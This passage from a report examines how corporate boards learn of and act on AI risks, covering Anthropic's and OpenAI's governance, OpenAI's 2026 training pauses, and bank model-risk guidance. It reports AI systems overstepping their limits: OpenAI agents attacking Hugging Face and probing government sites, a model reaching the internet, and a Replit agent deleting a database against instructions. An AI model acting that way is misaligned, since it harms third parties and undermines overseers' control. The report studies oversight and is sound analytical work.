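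Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The rewritten policy relies on published Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all of the company's deployed models together. If the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that the model's marginal risk is small, the board and the Trust must both approve the report, so either could block the plan by refusing.

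That is a real power, but executives partly control when it applies. If they conclude that a model is safe enough on its own merits, they don't need the marginal risk argument, and the approval rule doesn't apply. This can be hard to judge. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

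Outside reviewers could help directors make such judgements. GovAI explains that the policy requires an independent review if Anthropic has significantly redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, though the threshold for that label is very high. Under changes Anthropic made in April, the Trust must also approve the reviewers the company chooses, and it gets regular briefings. It can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, so it no longer has to rely entirely on the company's own account of its risks.

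The Trust's ultimate power is over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company. They can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. One of the founders, the company's president, also chairs the board.

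Replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to stop a release, and the Trust's power to do it may have limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, interpreted the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic's directors also work under a different rule from OpenAI's. According to the prospectus, they have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the company's public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Suppose a three-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales and slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic's directors could properly count the lost sales against the delay, but OpenAI's could do so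 only if losing the money would harm the mission.

Enforcement differs too. California's attorney general can hold OpenAI to its agreement. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how a benefit corporation's directors balance profit against public benefit, and shareholders seem unlikely to object when directors favor profit.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which made it subject to SEC rules requiring companies to disclose cyber incidents and how their boards oversee cyber risk. These rules could cover a theft of model weights or an AI agent breaking into Anthropic's own servers. They wouldn't cover a test showing that a model could help someone attack a power grid, because they apply only to threats to the company's systems. Investors may therefore learn more about how Anthropic's directors hear of cyber threats to the company than about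 how they hear of dangerous models.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks the other large American developers published in 2025 contain little about directors. Under Google's February 2025 version, the response to a dangerous capability goes to internal councils, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Microsoft's leaves the release decision to executive officers or their delegates and covers oversight by internal audit and the board in one sentence. Meta's leaves the decision to senior leaders, and xAI's assigns each risk to a specified type of owner inside the company.

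Their boards may still hear about AI risks. Microsoft, for example, has a board committee that oversees responsible AI. But at these companies, a finding has to pass through more layers of management to reach the board. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is part of Alphabet, so a test result might pass through two sets of executives before a director saw it. DeepMind spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose directors also oversee a rocket business.

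### How 12 frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each developer's score on each criterion, with supporting quotations and the reasons for the score.

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% on board oversight. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, scored 10% or less. Naver's framework is unusual because the board or its risk committee makes the final decision on issues that staff escalate. At OpenAI, executives decide and a board committee can step in.

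These scores are based on what companies' documents say rather than on how their boards work. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not do what they commit to in writing, and they checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality. OpenAI therefore received nearly full marks despite having a part-time committee with no known staff of its own, while Microsoft scored poorly even though a board committee oversees its AI work.

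Anthropic's low mark of 25% is more surprising, because the company had the highest overall score, 34% against a median of 18%. It also scored 75% for having an executive dedicated to risk, where the median was zero. Anthropic's policy at the time was to send important reports to the board, but it described no board committee to receive them, which may explain the low mark. If so, a company can score badly on this measure even when its directors are quite well informed.

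Both leading companies' scores are now out of date. Anthropic replaced the policy behind its score about two months after the study came out, and the Trust's right to briefings is newer still. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, six months before the agreement with California, so it doesn't mention that the SSC can halt a model that passes every threshold.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting that framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The old version had no safeguard standard for Critical models and said only that OpenAI would halt development until it had written one. A director reviewing Astra would therefore have had no published standard to check it against.

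In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The SSC could expect a report at each of these reviews.

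Governance is also where developers could improve most by copying each other. A company that matched the best of the 12 developers on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. The gap is smaller for analysing risks, perhaps because some of the methods don't exist yet, whereas a developer can set up a board committee without new research.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires developers to have a safety framework that describes the internal governance used to implement it. The law doesn't require this governance to include the board, so a developer could comply by truthfully stating that a committee of executives makes every decision. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework is still unclear.

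The law's one explicit duty to inform directors concerns whistleblowers. A large developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must give whoever raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share a disclosure with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

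This goes further than the cyber rules, which generally have the CISO or management report to the board. An engineer's warning can now reach directors even if every manager in between doesn't want it to. If such a law had covered SolarWinds, an employee worried about the company's security could have told the board without going through executives.

But the channel carries only warnings that employees choose to send, so it would miss a bad test result that staff handled in the usual way and that worried nobody enough to complain. A quarter is also a long time when OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to clearing Astra for launch. And anonymity may not protect employees much at a frontier developer, where perhaps five people know about a particular evaluation and executives could easily guess who complained.

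Fear of losing their jobs could keep staff quiet even when they have a legal channel for speaking up. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed a letter to the SSC and two other bodies a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They said the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff no longer knew what might get them fired. This is only their account, but directors who depend on staff for warnings would want to know whether it is true.

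It's also unclear which directors should get the quarterly disclosures at a company like OpenAI. Its governance framework makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with SB 53, and an LLC doesn't need to have directors. The agreement with California's attorney general would entitle the SSC's chair to see the disclosures if they go to the for-profit corporation's board, but might not if they stop at the subsidiary's officers.

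The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific about who should be responsible for what. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign agree to divide up four jobs: overseeing the management of systemic risk, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A developer can assign oversight to a committee of its supervisory board or to another suitable independent body. The executive who monitors how the company manages its risks must not also run the research or products that create them.

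The code also calls for the board and top executives to make sure that the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. This resembles New York's rule that directors confirm security has sufficient resources, and it may be the easiest part of the code for a director with no technical background to act on. But the code sets no timetable for reports to the overseers and gives the overseers no new power to stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

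An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Few developers do much internal auditing, and seven of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on it.

How much directors learn from the audits will depend partly on who receives the results first. US law requires the outside auditor of a listed company's accounts to report directly to the board's audit committee, so that the board doesn't have to rely on executives to pass on criticism of their own bookkeeping. If a safety auditor reported only to executives, they would decide how much of the criticism the board heard.

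## Have findings about frontier AI changed what boards decided?

Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI, largely because co-founder Elon Musk sued the company and its leaders had to testify under oath. To credit a board with a decision, an outsider needs to know what the finding was, when the directors heard about it, and what executives would have done without the board. In nearly every episode, at least one of these is unknown.

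### The firing of Sam Altman

In 2023 a six-person nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Its three insiders were chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board." They did not mention a dangerous model or a worrying test result in their announcement.

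Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, gave examples in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that he told the board an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, had approved three new features for GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Another time, an employee stopped a director after a long board meeting to ask about a test in India, where Microsoft had used GPT-4 without the panel's approval. Altman hadn't mentioned the test in the meeting.

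Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, mostly using material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year by then. Murati also testified, by video, that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth.

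At the trial in May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the Deployment Safety Board. She said the model in question wasn't a huge risk, but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). When Musk's lawyers asked Altman whether he was trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so," but accepted that there had been times in his life when he hadn't told the truth (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

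These witnesses weren't neutral, since Musk's side called Campbell to testify and Sutskever had his own vote to justify. But several people who worked closely with Altman described the same problem. Toner also asked for proof, a follow-up that directors without expertise rarely make.

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned five days after the board fired him. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

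OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its authority after a breakdown in trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." They also found that the firing didn't arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

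OpenAI relied on that review in its reply to Toner. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had been a research project, built on a model already available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the concern that ChatGPT was a dangerous new model, but it doesn't address whether directors could rely on what Altman told them about safety reviews.

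Toner's account and the law firm's conclusion can both be true. The directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him as their main source of information, on safety or anything else. No finding about a model seems to have prompted the decision, so the firing is weak evidence that findings change what boards decide.

OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman is better evidence of the limits of a board's formal powers than of whether risk findings change decisions. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him as chief executive, but they had to reverse the decision within a week because the staff sided with him, as anyone who joined the board later would know.

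### Two delays, described under oath

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members were Altman, three other directors and five technical leaders, including the heads of preparedness, security and safety systems (OpenAI, 2024). The committee therefore included people who would normally report to it. Altman was no longer a member when the committee became independent under Zico Kolter that September.

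One of the committee's first jobs was to review o1, a new OpenAI model that worked through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI reported that the committee had examined the launch criteria and the results of the model's safety tests. The company didn't report that the committee had delayed the launch or changed anything, and there is no other public sign that the findings affected the directors' decisions.

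In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. About six months later, he told the court about the committee's two formal requests for delay. According to Not For Private Gain, he added that the committee's requests for more data had often "wound up actually causing a delay" too.

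Kolter had an interest in showing that the committee did its job, since Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. But he was under oath, and the other side could have checked his answer against company records. A formal request also suggests that executives hadn't already planned to wait. These two delays are probably the best evidence that a board committee changed what a frontier developer did.

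Kolter's account would be stronger evidence if the public knew which models he meant, what the committee had learned about them, and how long their launches were delayed. A two-day delay so that staff can finish a report is very different from a two-month delay to build a new safeguard. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority. That may be because executives respect the committee, or because it has asked only for things they could easily give.

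One known delay may be one of the two. In July 2025, a week before OpenAI planned to release a model for anyone to download, Altman said his team needed more time for safety tests. Aidan Clark, who ran the research, said "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model once people had copies (The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025)). OpenAI released it on 5 August. Either a careful committee or the researchers might have asked for this delay, but Altman presented it as his team's decision.

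### Who stopped OpenAI's training in 2026?

The committee's biggest test came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff had warnings before the attack. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Staff fixed it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

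OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Until then, nobody at the company could have told the directors what had happened. The directors could have heard about the earlier warnings, but the campaigners found no public information on whether they did. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI repeatedly stopped work or delayed it.

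| When | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | Reason it gave | Who explained it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the attack | Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | The attack | The company, in August |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | Test results and expert assessments | The company |
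| For two weeks, reported on 18 August | Some training of its latest models | The attack, Astra's abilities and rapid research progress | The company and Altman |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | The need for more evidence that its safeguards worked | The company |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | The company |
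| Announced on 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' security concerns | The head of safety systems |

#### August

OpenAI explained its August decisions in two posts, neither of which mentions the board or the committee. The company's framework assigns such decisions to executives, and Altman also spoke as though the choice belonged to management. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime."

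The government doesn't seem to have ordered OpenAI to delay Astra. A White House official said the company had volunteered its plans for the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Public embarrassment is a more likely influence. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and within days of OpenAI's admission, outside experts suggested that the company might already have crossed its red lines (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack (Fortune (2026)). But in its own post, OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, and said it had paused some research immediately afterward.

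The Astra results probably added to a slowdown that had already begun. Earlier in the week of the 7 August announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

Executives most likely made the August decisions, under pressure from a very public failure. Some kind of pause would probably have happened whatever the directors thought. The public record doesn't show whether the committee asked for the pause, approved it or heard about it afterward.

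#### September

By September many people were urging OpenAI to slow down, including some of its own staff. Altman had discussed a voluntary pause, coordinated with rival companies, at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 16 September the company disclosed six more safety incidents and announced a new process for reporting such incidents internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A week later Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

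The timing of the September pause could suggest outside pressure. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. OpenAI decided to stop training hours later, according to the Associated Press story in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September and attributes it to a research model gaining limited internet access. If that date is right, the pause began five days before Friday's disclosure, so the disclosure can't have caused it, though executives may have known it was coming. OpenAI also described August's two-week training pause in the past tense, so the date a pause becomes public is weak evidence of why it happened.

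According to the company, a finding led directly to the September pause. It is not clear who made the decision. The Associated Press attributed the announcement to a company statement, which could reflect a decision by Altman, the committee or both.

A pause may also have hurt OpenAI less than it appeared to. Demand for Astra was so heavy in September that the company saved computing power by closing its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers. Chips that aren't training a model can sometimes be used to serve customers. This is only a guess about motive, but it is a reason not to assume that every pause is purely a sacrifice for safety.

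The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to trace, at least inside the company. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

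This is a clear example of a technical finding changing a release. The timing was awkward, because Altman was due to speak at OpenAI's developer conference the next day and would have no new model to show. But a White House meeting about AI was also scheduled for the next day, so a show of caution would have been useful. The committee may have reviewed the model too, since executives are supposed to brief it on major releases. But if researchers and the head of safety systems had already decided the model wasn't ready, there would have been no release for the committee to stop.

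### New people and faster rules

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, 11 days before the second pause began, but his arrival may not explain the pause. He had just written that he saw a 4% risk over the next year, and 15% over three years, of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and he listed slowing development among the things developers could do about it. However, the incident that OpenAI gave as its reason would have worried a board without him, and Altman was already discussing a pause around the time he arrived.

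Findings may have influenced the board's decision to appoint Christiano. OpenAI already had to add a nonprofit-only director by late October, so someone would have joined that autumn even without the attack on Hugging Face. But its agreement with California didn't require this person to be an AI safety researcher or to sit on the committee. Companies often change their boards after a breach, and OpenAI's choice fits that pattern. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

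By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Directors could read this warning without an executive passing it on. There is no sign that it changed a decision, and the September pause had begun before the resignation was reported.

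OpenAI also has staff make some decisions too quickly for any board to take part. Under rules it announced in August, an alert about the most serious kind of behaviour goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November the company had a central system that could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

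This is sensible, because waiting to reach a part-time director could delay a pause. It also means that a board will influence future pauses mostly through what it does beforehand. Directors can approve the 30-minute rule or insist on a stricter one, and later ask how often staff used it and how often a manager overruled them. Outsiders would see only the pause and would credit the staff who ordered it.

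### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

At the other large developers, too, findings have changed how companies release models, but the directors' part is even harder to see.

Anthropic's closest example of a finding changing a board's decision is from May 2025. The company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. If executives followed the company's policy at the time, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the finding while they could still object. But the policy already called for stronger safeguards in this situation, so the company would probably have made the same decision even if the directors hadn't read the finding.

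In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest cyber abilities. Its head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" than usual. That summer, Anthropic also had incidents in which models reached outside systems during tests after staff had accidentally given them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and sharing new models with selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

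Google reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction, and released it with extra precautions. In June 2024, Microsoft postponed Recall, an AI feature that regularly takes screenshots, after outside security researchers showed how easily a thief could read the stored data. As in many cyber cases, the company changed its plan after outsiders embarrassed it. Neither episode shows whether the board played a part, because the companies' public explanations were about the product and its safeguards.

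### Quiet oversight or ratification?

This record could come from a board that asks hard questions in private and gets its way without publicity, or from one that receives reports, agrees with the executives and occasionally asks for more data.

Boards may be acting on risk findings without the public knowing. For months, the public did not know that Kolter's committee had delayed a model, and without Musk's lawsuit it might still not know. Other boards may have made similar decisions that remain undisclosed. An effective committee might also seldom need to block a model. If executives know that it will reject a model with a serious unsolved problem, they will fix the problem before asking for approval. The committee's record would then look the same as that of a committee that approves everything.

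Supporters of the other reading can point to who made the known decisions, since executives or staff explained nearly all of those at OpenAI and the part-time committee has no known staff of its own. Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in May that the for-profit company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization." That is an odd description of a body whose committee can halt a release, but he was answering a question about safety researchers, so he may not have meant to play down the nonprofit's oversight.

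Kolter's testimony that the committee formally asked for two delays shows that it did not simply approve every release. But all the interventions he described came before a model's release, while the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. There is no public example of the committee stopping or changing a training run or an internal test, which is where OpenAI most needed someone to intervene in June.

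OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing anything useful to attackers. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose when the committee learned of each incident, how it responded, and when it has delayed a model. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires an annual public report on its mission, which would be an obvious place for the answers. Christiano wrote when he joined that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," but people outside OpenAI can't yet judge his own committee that way.

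## How do boards learn of risks from AI already in use?

Most companies buy AI or build modest systems of their own, and will never train a frontier model. They use AI to screen loan applications, answer customers, sort job candidates or write code. Their boards depend on staff to pass on bad news, as the insurer's board did with the claims server. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and faults in an AI system are often harder to notice than flaws in a server.

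### Why AI problems are hard to notice

A security team can scan its network for machines and check them against public lists of known flaws, but few companies have an equally good way to find AI tools and their risks. An employee can open a chatbot in a browser without asking anyone, and a supplier can add AI to software the company already uses. *Stop Hallucinating* (Solway and Flynn, 2026) describes a fictional company where the chief operating officer, the chief information officer and several business units each introduce AI tools separately. After a customer complains, no executive can say which models the company uses, what data they receive or who can turn them off.

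Directors' own use of AI may be adding to the problem. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 US directors had used generative AI for board work in the past six months. More than half said their company had no guidance on how directors should use it.

Even when a company knows about a system, it may not be able to inspect it. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications may never learn what data the supplier trained it on. If the supplier releases a new version, the bank's old test results describe a model it no longer uses. A model can also get worse without changing, which engineers call drift. For example, a loan model trained on people who borrowed when interest rates were low may misjudge applicants once rates rise.

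Some wrong decisions also look normal in the bank's figures. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans in a year. The model accepts 6,000 of them, and 180 (3%) fail to repay. The next year it turns down another 500 people who are no riskier than the ones it accepts. The bank lends to 5,500 people and 165 fail to repay. The default rate is still 3%, but 485 people who would have repaid didn't get a loan.

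The bank can't tell which rejected applicants these 500 were, because it can't know whether someone it rejected would have repaid. It would see that it was lending less, but a manager could easily blame the economy. If most of the 500 belonged to one ethnic group, the bank might be breaking the law, and it would probably find out only by comparing acceptance rates between groups.

Bad advice from a chatbot is just as easy to miss. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy for bereaved travellers, and the case became known because the customer took it to a tribunal and won. Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot presumably never realise it, or don't think it's worth a legal fight.

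Other AI failures are as obvious as a cyberattack. In July 2025, a software founder reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a company database after he told it not to change anything. As more companies let AI act on their systems and not just give advice, more failures will probably be easy to notice like this one, but they can also do more damage.

### How many boards oversee AI?

Some researchers poll directors, as in Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member's *AI in the boardroom* (2025) and NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025). Others count what companies disclose to shareholders, mostly in the proxy statements they send before annual votes. These counts include the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026), ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap*, and an ISS figure in JD Supra's *ISS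 Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) gives the number of technology committees.

| Measure | Result | Sample and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board has formal policies on AI governance or oversight | 22% | Directors of US listed companies, published September 2025 | Diligent |
| Full board sets aside time for AI | Over 62% | Directors and others serving listed companies' boards, July 2025 | NACD |
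| Company discloses board oversight of AI | 54% | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance |
| Company names AI as a board oversight issue | Over 20%, up from 3.2% in 2023 | S&P 500, 2025 | JD Supra |
| Company discloses board oversight of AI | 8% (245 of 3,048) | US companies, January 2026 | ISS |
| Board has a technology committee | 17%, up from 15% in 2021 | S&P 500, 2026 | PwC |

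The 22% comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026), which also reports that another 60% of directors had discussed a policy or planned to. Diligent describes its polling as a "focus-group style survey" of selected directors, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the gap between NACD's 62% and Diligent's 22% is believable, because discussing AI is much easier than agreeing on rules for it.

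Company size could explain most of the difference between the three disclosure figures. If all three counts used the same definition, about 54% of the 100 largest companies disclosed board oversight, compared with roughly 12% of the next 400 and 6% of the rest. Smaller companies also use AI and have fewer staff to check it.

Practice also differs in Europe. *Board Oversight of Cybersecurity & AI* (2026) reports that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, found board oversight of AI at around seven in ten large European companies. More than nine in ten clearly assign oversight of cybersecurity.

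As with cybersecurity, disclosing oversight doesn't show that it happens. The bank could truthfully name a committee in its proxy statement even if that committee had never heard of the loan model. A board may also do something its company doesn't disclose, as EY warned when it reviewed large companies' cyber disclosures in 2024. The counts therefore can't distinguish real oversight from symbolic oversight, and they are better evidence of what companies think investors want to read than of what directors do.

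Boards that discuss AI don't necessarily discuss its risks. PwC tells directors to oversee risks and controls, but also to question whether management is "moving bold enough and fast enough." PwC, which sells advice on adopting AI, reports that S&P 500 companies investing more than 0.5% of revenue in AI beat the median shareholder return in their sectors by 21%. That may be partly because successful companies have more money to invest. Still, a bank director who reads that figure may be more interested in why the bank has so few AI systems than in whether its loan model is fair.

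Companies are trying to add AI expertise to their boards. EY found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. However, 71% of directors told PwC that AI was the skill their board most needed to strengthen.

### How banks report on their models

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set prices, judge borrowers and estimate losses, and they have the most developed system for telling directors when those models go wrong. The Federal Reserve and the OCC described it in guidance in 2011, and the FDIC, another bank regulator, adopted that guidance in 2017. It worked roughly like this:

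- **Inventory.** The bank kept a list of the models it used, with the results of its checks and any unresolved problems.
- **Validation.** People with enough independence to criticise a model checked its design and compared its predictions with what actually happened. They also recorded how often staff overruled it.
- **Limits.** Risk staff could restrict a model's use.
- **Reports.** Managers regularly told the board about significant risks from individual models and from all of them together. Internal auditors reported their findings to the board or its delegate.
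- **Decision.** Directors made sure the total risk was within their tolerance, and ordered changes where necessary.

Counting how often staff overrule a model is especially useful. The default rate doesn't show when a model turns down good borrowers, but loan officers who meet those borrowers may notice. If officers overrule the model often, or if their changes regularly improve results, the model probably needs work. The regulators also expected banks to test models they had bought, ask suppliers for test results and known limitations, and plan for losing access to them.

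The OCC began loosening this system in 2025, when it told community banks they did not have to validate their models every year. On 17 April 2026, all three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps inventories and validation as good practice but does not mention bank directors. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a general remark about clear roles and accountability replaced the board's specific responsibilities.

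The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against lawbreaking or unsafe practices. The old guidance wasn't formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations," which were risky for a bank to ignore.

The revision also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It covers a conventional loan-scoring model, for example, but not a chatbot that explains loans to customers. The regulators said they would ask for comments on how banks should manage the risks of the excluded systems. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) notes that the OCC considers advanced AI hard to explain and says methods for validating it are still developing.

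On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the board and senior managers "may" name accountable executives and receive information on important uses. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but examiners may still ask about these practices, so banks that expect the question have some reason to prepare.

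The OCC (2026) suggests ranking AI systems by what could go wrong and how much they can do without a person, not by how sophisticated they are. For example, a simple agent that can move money may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. A director with no technical background could use this idea straight away.

State regulators have become more specific about AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so many banks below the $30 billion line may still face detailed questions.

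Under the 2001 guidelines on information security, a bank's directors should still get a yearly report that covers security tests and breaches, but no federal guidance now specifically calls for telling them if the bank's loan model has been rejecting creditworthy applicants. Large banks that built reporting systems under the old guidance will probably keep them, since much of the work is already done, but a bank starting now has less reason to include its board.

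### What investors can demand

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how, if at all, their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. If each company defined its terms consistently across its filings, counts of disclosures would at least be more reliable. But the committee can only advise, and the SEC's current chair wants companies to disclose less, so the SEC seems unlikely to adopt the recommendations soon.

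Proxy advisers have more immediate influence, because many large funds consider their recommendations before voting on directors. Under its policy, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. Harm to the bank's rejected applicants would count only if it eventually cost the bank money. ISS-Corporate reports that in the annual survey by ISS, Glass Lewis's main rival, 58% of investors thought companies that use AI heavily should already be applying a global framework to assess its risks.

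Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote. There were nine proposals about companies' use of AI in 2025, the same number as in 2024. AI's share of technology proposals rose only because there were fewer proposals on other technology subjects. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article treats the nine proposals in 2025 as a sign of growing concern, but they are weak evidence of growth.

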